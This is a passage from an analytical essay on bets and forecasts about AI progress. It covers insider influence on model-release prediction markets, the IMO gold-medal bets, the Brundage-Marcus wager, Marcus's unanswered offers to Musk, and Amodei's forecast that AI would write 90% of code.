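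A launch manager can influence the release date, unlike an engineer who only reads the calendar. Release dates often depend on small choices, such as whether to wait for one more test or avoid a rival's event, and a one-day delay may do the company very little harm.

How much control this gives the manager depends on the contract. Polymarket had contracts on whether Gemini 3.0 would be released on a specific day and others on whether it would be released by a deadline. Struct's *Will Gemini 3.0 be released on November 17, 2025?* lists 448 traders and a volume of $497,000. The model was released the next day. Struct's *Will Gemini 3.0 be released by November 30?* lists 3,568 traders and a volume of $6 million.

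A hypothetical manager plans to launch a model on 18 November and can move the date by two days either way. The figures below are invented, and in each bet the possible win and possible loss add up to $50,000.

| Contract | Chance if the manager helps | Chance if the manager obstructs | Influence | Largest incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released on 18 November | 95% | 0% | 0.95 | $47,500 |
| Released on 17 November | 90% | 0% | 0.90 | $45,000 |
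| Released by 30 November | 99% | 98% | 0.01 | $500 |

The manager knows the plan in all three cases but has real control over only the one-day contracts. A deadline contract would be just as easy to control if the planned launch fell within a day or two of the deadline. The terms for Gemini 3.0 used Eastern time, so a launch at 9:30 p.m. in California would have counted as the next day. Opening a public waitlist early could also have settled the question before the model was ready for everyone.

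An outsider can't tell from the trades whether a winning bettor knew the release date or controlled it, because both look like a successful bet on an unlikely date. The company's records could show which. If the schedule already listed the winning date before the bet, the bettor only needed to read it. If the bettor changed the schedule after betting, without a good reason, control is the more likely explanation. Grantham-Philips reports that Polymarket's revised rules bar users from trading if they may have confidential information or could influence the outcome, so the rules cover both cases.

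Only a few people at an AI company can change a model's release date, and probably more know it in advance. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* sorts political markets by who decides the outcome. An outcome decided by one person is easier to manipulate, but fewer people know it in advance than when a group decides. Signs of insider trading were strongest in the markets where a group decides. A model launch resembles a group decision because engineers, marketing staff and outside partners may all learn the date.

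In cases outside AI, bettors have had more control over the outcome. Prosecutors have charged a former special forces soldier over bets on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He helped plan the operation that captured Maduro, according to *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. A planner can affect whether a mission succeeds, although the US president decides whether it goes ahead. In June 2026, Fortune carried a report that federal investigators were looking into whether George Santos, a former congressman, had bet against his own actions. If so, he came much closer than the soldier to having complete control over the outcome.

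There is no documented case of anyone at an AI company moving a release date to win a bet. Among the flagged OpenAI trades, the closest to a case of influence was a bet on Altman's return, not on a model release. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed him, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded from it again. The board hadn't yet agreed to take him back, so even an insider couldn't have known the outcome. The bettor may have been a stranger who guessed well. If they worked at OpenAI, they may also have joined the hundreds of employees who threatened to leave unless he returned, but one more signature would have added very little to his chances.

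## The bet an OpenAI researcher declined on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

About two months before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2025, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown offered to bet a colleague that their company's AI would reach gold-medal standard. The colleague saw no real chance of that and liked the odds, but declined because betting against the team would be "bad vibes". He might have made the bet on Polymarket, where a pseudonym would have hidden him from his colleagues.

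Brown tells the story in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the project's three core members after their model had succeeded. Because they already knew the result, they may remember the doubts as stronger than they were, and Brown gives only his side of the conversation.

### The milestone and two outside forecasts

The IMO is a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, three in each of two sessions lasting four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. About 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Four complete solutions are sometimes enough for gold, but contestants needed five in 2025.

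Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, argued in November 2021 about how soon an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano set out their positions the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. To count, the AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the contestants' time limits.

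They staked no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", and if none did, Christiano would get an eighth of a bit. These amounts come from comparing the probabilities that each man gave to what happened:

Yudkowsky's credit if an AI wins gold = log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

Christiano's credit if none does = log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) = 0.13 bits

Yudkowsky was therefore risking 0.13 bits to win 1, which gives a break-even probability of 0.13 ÷ 1.13, or about 12%. This is between their two credences, so both could expect to gain. One bit means an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano suggested this at first, then conceded that it would be reasonable to update much less, because neither had thought about the question for long.

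Both men thought gold unlikely. Even Yudkowsky, at 16%, was giving an 84% chance that no AI would manage it by 2025.

Christiano had never worked on programs that prove theorems, and neither man could do much to affect whether the milestone was reached. This makes it easier to take their odds as what they believed than it is with Brown's. Concern for their reputations may still have affected the odds they gave. Christiano first said that gold was significantly more than five years away, then raised his probability after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He later wrote that wanting to stay consistent with his first answer had probably kept his final figure too low.

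Other outsiders also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a large 2022 forecasting tournament. Experts in the field gave a 21.4% chance to the score that AI later reached on MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave it 9.3%.

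### From "really unlikely" to gold

Alexander Wei, who led the OpenAI project, hadn't expected it to succeed so soon either. In Wei's first week at the company, Brown asked him when a model would win gold, and Wei thought 2025 was "really unlikely". He had also been cautious in 2021, when, as a doctoral student, he forecast that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

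About six months before the contest, Wei's ideas for a new training technique started to come together. OpenAI already trained its models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer. A proof several pages long is much harder to check, and Wei's technique improved results on such hard-to-check tasks. Brown recalls a fair amount of scepticism at OpenAI, but managers let researchers pursue their own ideas, and some people changed their minds after seeing the early results.

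The final push lasted about two months. Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu were the core team, though they relied on models and computing systems that many others at OpenAI had built. Hsu remembers that the mood wasn't very optimistic, and that the model still had to improve quite a bit a month or two before the contest. Wei thought they had a strong chance, but that the result would depend on which kinds of problems came up.

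Influence over an outcome improves a person's forecast only once they know how they will use it. Few people had more influence than Wei over whether an OpenAI model would win gold in 2025, but his first forecast didn't reflect this because he didn't yet have the technique that would make the difference. Donald Michie, by contrast, apparently had a plan when he asked David Levy for a side bet on his own chess program.

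Brown offered the bet at about the time the final push began, so he may have been expressing an intention as well as a forecast. His colleague may have been judging the model as it was then, and Brown what it could become after two months of work. If they had each given odds conditional on the push going ahead, they could have seen whether they really disagreed about the research.

### Why the pessimist stayed out

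According to Brown, the colleague said he would gladly take two-to-one odds against gold. For example, he might have risked $200 to win $100 if the model fell short. That bet breaks even when failure is two thirds likely, so he must have thought gold less than one third likely. Brown would have been risking $100 to win $200, which is worthwhile if he thought gold more than one third likely. Even if they had made the bet, it wouldn't have shown that Brown thought gold more likely than not.

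The refusal would have been much more misleading. An outsider who knew only that the colleague had turned down these odds, and assumed that he cared only about the money, would conclude that he thought gold at least one third likely, when he actually thought it less likely than that.

Loyalty distorts the odds at which someone will bet against their own team. Suppose that doing so feels as bad to them as losing $50. Risking $200 to win $100 gains them 100 − 300p dollars on average, where p is the probability they assign to gold. They will accept only if this is more than $50, so p must be below 16.7%. Someone for whom the bet feels as bad as losing $150 will never accept, because the most they can win is $100.

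| Bet against gold | Accepts below this credence: no discomfort | $50 discomfort | $150 discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk $20 to win $10 | 33.3% | never | never |
| Risk $200 to win $100 | 33.3% | 16.7% | never |
| Risk $2,000 to win $1,000 | 33.3% | 31.7% | 28.3% |

Larger stakes make loyalty matter less, but a large bet can also lead researchers to change their work, as it did for the researcher who gave up a weekend for extra testing. A bet too small to change the work may also be too small to overcome loyalty. A large bet is therefore a better measure of what colleagues with little influence on the project believe than of what the people running it believe.

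One refusal is only an anecdote, but sports fans and voters often behave the same way. *Betting your favorite to win* (Morewedge, Tang and Larrick, 2018) found that people were very reluctant to bet against the presidential candidates and teams they supported. In two of the experiments, more than 45% of college sports fans turned down a free $5 bet against their own team.

Optimism can't explain why fans would refuse a free bet against their own team. Even a fan who is 95% sure that the team will win gains 25 cents on average by accepting, and can't lose anything. Morewedge and colleagues concluded that people refused because accepting would conflict with seeing themselves as loyal supporters. They also found that people were more willing to bet against their own side when the reward was larger, which fits the pattern in the table.

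*Most people won’t bet against favorite candidates, teams*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that fear of reprisals didn't explain the reluctance either. Reprisals are a more realistic worry at work, because an employee who bets against a colleague's project has to keep working with that colleague, and perhaps for them, whereas a fan's team will never hear about a $5 bet. The pressure may well be stronger inside an AI company than in these experiments.

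As a result, the bets that outsiders hear about will tend to be too optimistic. Suppose three out of ten researchers at a laboratory expect a project to succeed and seven expect it to fail. If all three optimists bet but only one of the pessimists does, outsiders will see four bets, three of them on success. They may conclude that most of the researchers are confident, when 70% expect failure. This adds to any bias from people choosing to work on what they believe in.

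When insiders bet against their own team, the bet is strong evidence of their doubt, because they had to overcome the discomfort of betting against colleagues as well as accept the odds. Experienced engineers at Google made such bets, and earned play money by betting against their colleagues' optimism. It probably helped that they were trading in a market with hundreds of participants, whereas the OpenAI researcher would have had to tell Brown directly that his project would fail.

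The optimists may still be right. Brown was right about gold, and the outsiders with no loyalty to OpenAI were mostly too pessimistic. An observer who discounted Brown's offer because it came from a team member would have done worse than one who took it at face value.

### Could it be done, and would anyone try?

Public odds on an AI gold medal fell from about 50% to about 26% within roughly a week, shortly before OpenAI announced its result. One forum commentator put the fall down to a lack of news that anyone was trying. If so, the price was combining two separate questions:

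chance of an AI gold = chance that someone tries × chance of success if they try

Suppose traders thought a serious attempt had a 65% chance of success. A price of 50% then implies a 77% chance that someone was trying, and a price of 26% implies a 40% chance. The price could have fallen by almost half without anyone changing their mind about what AI could do. A reader who took the 26% as a measure of AI's mathematical ability would have put it 39 points below the traders' own estimate.

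A price of 26% still implies at least a 26% chance of success if someone tries, because the chance that someone tries can't be more than 100%. This is not quite the same as the chance that a randomly chosen laboratory would succeed if made to enter, because companies are more likely to try when their private tests have gone well.

The silence shouldn't have lowered the odds so much. For it to cut the chance of an attempt from 77% to 40%, traders would have to believe that a company making an attempt would keep it quiet only about 20% of the time. Secrecy was much more likely than that, because a company would look foolish if it announced an attempt and then missed gold, but would lose nothing by failing in private. If a company making an attempt would stay quiet 90% of the time, the silence should have lowered the chance of an attempt only from 77% to 75%, and the price from 50% to 49%. According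 to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, several AI companies tested their models quietly during the contest.

The commentator's explanation may be incomplete. Results for models already on the market came out shortly before OpenAI's announcement, and *TheBayesian's Shortform* notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 31%. In response, some traders may have lowered their estimate of what AI could do. We can't tell from the price alone how much each cause contributed to the fall.

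The two men also worded the question differently. Yudkowsky's 16% was for the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025, whether or not anyone used it. Christiano wanted something easier to check. In a comment on a market that tracked their bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said he would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems. He would accept a company's grading of its own answers if the grading looked defensible. He would not accept the best of a hundred attempts by one company, but if a hundred companies each made one attempt, a single success would be enough.

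These terms added a third condition, that the company had to tell people about the result. A trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* pointed out that a company that thought it was close to very powerful AI might keep a gold medal secret. Another market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest.

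Polymarket's version used different criteria again. Its rules, given in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, relied on two organised challenges, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, to show that an AI had won. The IMO Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, a condition Yudkowsky had called a foolish obstacle in 2021. "Yes" tickets ended up trading at a tenth of a cent even though two companies had by then announced gold-medal scores, so the price was badly misleading as a forecast of AI's ability.

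### Two laboratories with the same score

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that its model had scored 35 out of 42, just enough for gold. The model had solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limits, without the internet or other tools. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof and agreed on every score, according to the announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model wrote that it had no answer to the sixth problem.

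Two days later Google DeepMind announced that its own model had solved the same five problems for the same score, and the contest's official coordinators had graded its work. Luong and Lockhart, who led that project, describe a large improvement on 2024, when the company's systems scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, but needed two to three days of computing and experts to translate the problems into a formal language. The 2025 model read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit.

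So if Wei, Hsu and Brown had decided against their final push, an AI would still have reached gold-medal standard that month. Their decision determined whether OpenAI had a gold medal to announce, but had very little effect on when AI reached the milestone.

Rivals can reduce one team's influence on whether any AI wins gold. Suppose, as an invented example, that four teams each have a 40% chance of gold. If their chances are independent, at least one wins gold 87% of the time, or 78% if one team stays out. By taking part, that team raises its own chance of gold by 40 percentage points, but the chance that any AI wins gold by only about 9.

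Real teams' results aren't independent, because the teams all face the same problems. Suppose instead that the problems are easy for AI half the time, giving each team a 75% chance, and hard the other half, giving each a 5% chance. Each team still has a 40% chance overall.

| | Chance that any of four teams wins gold | Same chance if one team stays out | One team's influence on any AI winning gold |
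|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 87% | 78% | 0.09 |
| Shared luck with the problems | 59% | 56% | 0.03 |

In the second case, one team's work rarely changes the outcome, because when that team succeeds, others usually do too. The 2025 contest looks more like the second case. Harmonic, a much smaller company, also solved the five easier problems, using formal proofs. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles then got gold-medal performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro without any further training by organising how the model worked through the problems.

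The wording of a forecast therefore matters a lot. Brown offered to bet that "we" would win gold, a result his own work could affect. Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet was about any AI, so even someone on the OpenAI team would have had little control over it. The teams did influence each other somewhat, though, because laboratories have a stronger reason to try when they expect their rivals to try. If one company had been known to be staying out, others might have worked less hard.

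### How much the medal showed

The research group Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the result revealed little about progress in AI, mainly because of the problems that happened to come up. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Chen gave the five problems that the models solved ratings between 5 and 25, and he gave the sixth a 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below, and only two others had a problem rated 50.

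AI could already solve harder problems than the five the new models solved. In May 2025 Google had reported that a model solved one rated 30 in the American national contest, and its specialised system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The gold medals therefore placed the new models somewhere in the very wide range between medium and extreme difficulty. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because each model could submit only one answer per problem and made no logical slips in the five it solved.

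If Epoch AI is right, winning the bet was partly luck. An ordinary contest has two hard problems rather than one, and the same models might have solved only four problems there. The colleague who turned Brown down could have judged the model quite accurately and still have lost his money. The 26% price also looks even less like a sensible estimate of AI's ability, since on that reading the medal required little beyond what models had already done.

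Brown's account seems to conflict with this, because he wrote that the result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. But the method, rather than the score, may have surprised them. TheBayesian suggested that Google's 2024 system might well have won gold on the 2025 problems, and was much more impressed that a general reasoning model had done it in ordinary language. A bet on gold pays the same whichever kind of system wins. John McCarthy's chess bet had the same weakness, since a win by any kind of program would have counted.

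Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won. He had written in 2022 that gold would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, though by somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any contest up to 2025, and had particularly doubted that a language model could handle hard combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. The problem that both companies' models failed to solve was in combinatorics. But at the 2026 contest, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both got perfect scores, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).

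## Miles Brundage's bet with Gary Marcus and the offers Elon Musk did not take up

Leaving an AI company removes much of the pressure that kept Noam Brown's colleague from betting against gold. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. His last post was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence. On 30 December he made a bet with Gary Marcus, a scientist, author and prominent sceptic of generative AI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027.

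Brundage had recently worked at one of the leading laboratories but no longer had any say in what it did. He could therefore base his odds on what he had learned there rather than on a plan of his own to reach the milestone.

### Ten tasks at ten to one

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both men decides who wins.

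| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate, engaging obituaries and short biographies; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Human experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

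Brundage can afford only two failures. Even if AI does all six of the easier tasks, he needs two of the hardest four.

Brundage's break-even probability is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. Readers can infer much less about Marcus's beliefs, because he would expect to gain even if he thought AI had a 90% chance of success. The published terms include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

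### What a charity bet measures

The 91% is harder to interpret because, according to a footnote, both men pledged to give away their own sums whoever wins. The winner only chooses where the $22,000 goes, so if Brundage wins, he still donates $20,000, but to a charity of his choice.

How much that matters to Brundage depends on what he thinks of Marcus's charity. Suppose he values a dollar given to his own charity as much as a dollar in his pocket, and a dollar given to Marcus's charity at 80 cents.

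| Arrangement | Brundage's gain if he wins | His loss if he loses | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cash bet | $2,000 | $20,000 | 91% |
| Only the loser donates | $2,000 | $4,000 | 67% |
| Both donate, and would have done so anyway | $400 | $4,000 | 91% |
| Both donate, but only because of the bet | $2,000 | $2,400 | 55% |

In the last row, Brundage gives up $20,000 either way. If he loses, the whole $22,000 goes to Marcus's charity, a donation he values at $17,600, so he is $2,400 worse off than if he had never bet. An outsider can therefore infer a 91% credence from the bet only by assuming that both men would have given the money away anyway.

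Even on that assumption, the stakes are a fifth of what they appear to be, so reputation could influence the decision more. The terms describe the bet as a "trackable test" of views Brundage had already stated, and backing away from those views could have been embarrassing. If avoiding that embarrassment was worth $1,000 to him, he would accept the cash bet if he thought his chance of winning was above 86%, but the bet in the third row if he thought it was above 68%.

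These calculations probably make Brundage look less confident than he was. He gave Marcus ten-to-one odds, though even odds would have been enough to test his views. In 2025 he also forecast AI that was "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, according to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*. The bet is useful mainly because it turns that broad claim into a list of tasks with a deadline and judges. Both men say they wanted to contribute concrete predictions to public discussion rather than to make money.

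### Who can still affect each task

Brundage has very little influence over AI research now, and what he has may work against his bet. He thinks progress will be very rapid by default but someone should put "brakes" on it, so he would be more likely to lose if governments followed his advice. Even if he could raise the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, that would add at most $22 to his expected winnings, given the $22,000 at stake.

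He has more influence over the judging. The terms don't name the judges, so either man can object to a candidate. The two men have also clarified some of the tasks since making the bet. The obituaries must match those in *The New York Times* in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they narrowed the proof task to papers that rely on mathematics already in computer-checked libraries, or close to it. An AI must convert 20 such papers from different fields without failure.

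AI companies can affect the proof task by choosing what to train for. *AI #185* reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company could make its models better at mathematics but was choosing not to focus on it. Even so, the task now looks well within reach. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model generated the proof, and the company used GPT-6 Astra to convert it to computer-checkable form and verify it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to 76,000.

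Someone still has to choose 20 papers and run the test. People who use AI can affect a milestone just by attempting it. For example, OpenAI asked Astra to try a batch of open mathematical problems, and it solved ten. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* suggests that the main barrier to a new result is often that nobody has asked the right question.

The terms suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so attempting all ten could take up to $10 million and 100 person-weeks. Neither man would spend that to win a $22,000 bet. The judges may therefore count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, which gives them some of the influence that users would otherwise have.

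They will have even more influence over the discovery task. The Riemann proof is an obvious candidate, but they would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether working with Alpoge meets the condition of "little or no human involvement". If they accept a mathematical discovery, Brundage could reach eight with the six easier tasks, the proofs and the discovery. He wouldn't need a prize-worthy book or screenplay, but AI would have to complete all eight of the other tasks. Companies can train models to write better fiction, but no computer can check whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

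The closest evidence on the video-game task is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%. The bet allows some tailoring but not a system designed for a single task, so the judges might have to decide which kind of result to credit. Mastering these environments is also easier than mastering "almost any" new video game.

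People already disagree about the novel task, which anyone can easily try by giving a model a new book and asking questions about it. Taylor, reviewing predictions about 2025, thought that AI could perhaps pass. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote in early September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet and wrote this before the Riemann proof, so his count is neither neutral nor current. But he correctly forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor agrees that none did.

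At the start of the bet, in January 2025, 54 outside forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If they were right, a cash bet on his terms would have lost him $16,260 on average. The forecast is nearly two years old, and progress has since been faster than many forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, while AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Brundage's chances are probably well above 17% now, though he could still lose on one or two tasks that depend on taste.

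Brundage could lose the bet even if AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, since hardly anyone could do them. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

### The offers to Musk

Marcus had already tried to arrange much larger bets with Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and in 2023 founded the AI company xAI. In 2022 Musk said AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that it would not, and proposed five tests covering films, novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, bug-free code and mathematical proofs. AI would have to pass at least three for Musk to win.

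The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on its website. Musk didn't respond, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022).

By April 2024 Musk had brought his forecast forward, guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk again said nothing, and his staff didn't answer an enquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. After another optimistic forecast that October, Marcus wrote that his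 million-dollar offer still stood (quoted in Mind Matters).

| Bet or offer | Forecast in question | Stake against it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2022 | AGI by 2029 | $100,000, later $500,000 | none |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | $1 million, later $10 million | none |
| Brundage, December 2024 | eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $2,000 | accepted, risking $20,000 |

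The 2024 offer was probably a bad bet for Musk. Marcus took the forecast to mean that AI could do any intellectual work that any human could. On that reading, Marcus could win by finding a single exception. He wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he wouldn't accept the bet either if he were Musk. Taylor later judged the forecast mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to assess.

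The 2022 offer looks much better for Musk. The Metaculus page on Brundage's bet also lists a question that appears to match the 2022 terms, on whether more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements will happen before 2030. Forecasters gave that a 96% chance. At that probability, Musk would gain $460,000 on average from a $500,000 bet at even odds. Forecasters may have been less confident in 2022, but it would be odd to treat Musk's silence as a sign that he expected to lose.

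### Why a leader's silence reveals so little

Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that it was little more than a hunch. They also suggested that talk of AGI might help Tesla by drawing attention away from problems with its self-driving software. Musk's silence may reflect weak confidence, but there are other possible explanations even if he believed the forecast.

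The money was trivial to Musk, and Wadhwa and Marcus themselves called half a million dollars "chump change". For someone with a hypothetical fortune of $200 billion, $10 million is the same share of wealth as $5 is for someone with $100,000, and few people would spend an afternoon negotiating definitions with a critic for $5.

Musk may also have had little to gain in reputation from winning. Suppose winning a public $1 million bet would be worth $3 million to a leader, including the publicity, and losing would cost $21 million because investors and recruits would take later promises less seriously. The break-even probability is then 21 ÷ 24, or 87.5%. A leader would therefore refuse the bet whether they sincerely thought the milestone 75% likely or only 10% likely.

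Lawyers might advise against the bet too. The head of a public company can call a forecast made in an interview a guess, but signed terms with a date could help shareholders who later claim the company misled them. Judging the bet would also cause arguments, because a leader with his own AI company could help produce the system that supposedly won it.

Musk has never given a reason, and observers had little to learn from his silence because they already expected it. Marcus mentions a prediction market in which 93% thought that Musk wouldn't take the 2024 bet. Treat this as a 93% chance of no acceptance, and suppose that an observer thought it 50% likely that Musk believed his own forecast. Silence would count most heavily against him if only a sincere Musk would ever have accepted. Even then, the chance that he was sincere falls only to

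(50% − 7%) ÷ 93% = 46%.

The same expectation makes the offer weaker evidence about Marcus. He had good reasons to doubt the forecast, but someone who expects no reply can offer a large bet with little risk of having to pay.

Changing the terms could help distinguish between the explanations. Each change below removes one possible obstacle, so acceptance would suggest that the obstacle had mattered.

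| Possible reason for declining | Change to the offer |
|---|---|
| the stake is trivial | a much larger sum |
| losing in public would cost too much standing | a private bet for the same sum |
| the bet creates legal risks | a milestone unrelated to the leader's companies |
| the terms don't match the forecast | the leader's own definition, with an independent judge |
| confidence is weak | much better odds for the leader |

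Noam Brown's colleague explained that he liked the odds but didn't want to bet against his team, so readers can distinguish what he believed from why he refused. Musk didn't reply to Marcus, so he gave no reason for not betting. Raising the stake from $1 million to $10 million tested only whether the first sum had been too small.

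## Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would soon be writing 90 percent of code, and he has since said publicly that the forecast came true. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a tool that lets them write and run software. He staked no money on the forecast and set no resolution criteria, so he could later help decide what it had meant.

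### What Amodei said in March 2025

Amodei made the forecast on 10 March 2025, in answer to a question about jobs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

The second claim is much weaker than the first, because a claim that something may happen is almost impossible to prove wrong. Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make them more productive until it took over those tasks too. So he wasn't forecasting that nine in ten programmers would be out of work by September.

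Amodei gave no probability for the 90% forecast, although a few minutes earlier he had given 70% or 80% to a larger claim, that AI would match Nobel laureates in many fields within two to four years. He also didn't say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code produced anywhere. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, seems to have read it the same way, since he disagreed and predicted 20% to 30%. Google was already reporting that AI wrote more than 25% of its new code.

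Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts Claude's share of the company's code at a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. A forecast of 90% by September was therefore bold even if it applied only to Anthropic.

### From all code to some teams

In early September 2025, a few days before the six months ran out, The Information judged the forecast as a claim about all code and concluded that it had not come true. Its reporters had asked Claude, which gave the forecast an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of an AI startup, gave the reporters a similar account. He said he wouldn't have been surprised by 90% for the visible parts of websites and apps,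 but he thought the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

Amodei judged the forecast on a smaller body of code. In October, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he said that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Press coverage didn't always keep this qualification. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) reported the forecast as fulfilled, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed "many teams" to "most teams".

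Amodei has far more influence over how much of Anthropic's code AI writes than over how much of the world's code it writes. Millions of programmers and their employers determine the worldwide share, and no chief executive can change it much in six months. At Anthropic, the leadership can tell staff to use Claude, choose which code to count and decide when to publish a number. There is no sign that Amodei ordered anyone to reach 90%, and engineers already had a reason to use Claude because it saved them work. But the choice of which code to count can affect whether the forecast appears to have come true, even if AI writes the same amount of code.

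Some invented figures show how much this flexibility is worth. Suppose a forecaster would have given these chances in March:

| What has to reach 90% by September | Chance |
|---|---|
| all code | 2% |
| all code merged at the forecaster's company | 20% |
| all code at the company, including throwaway scripts | 50% |
| code on some of the company's teams | 80% |

A forecaster who can pick the row afterwards has at least an 80% chance of being able to claim success, although the audience heard a forecast with a 2% chance. That success would also be much weaker evidence that AI is improving very fast. Suppose AI's share of all code had a 40% chance of reaching 90% if AI were improving very fast and a 2% chance if it weren't. Reaching 90% would then be 20 times as likely in the fast case. If the chance that some teams reach 90% is 95% in the fast case and 60% in the slow one, their success is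 only about 1.6 times as likely in the fast case.

### Redwood Research's estimates

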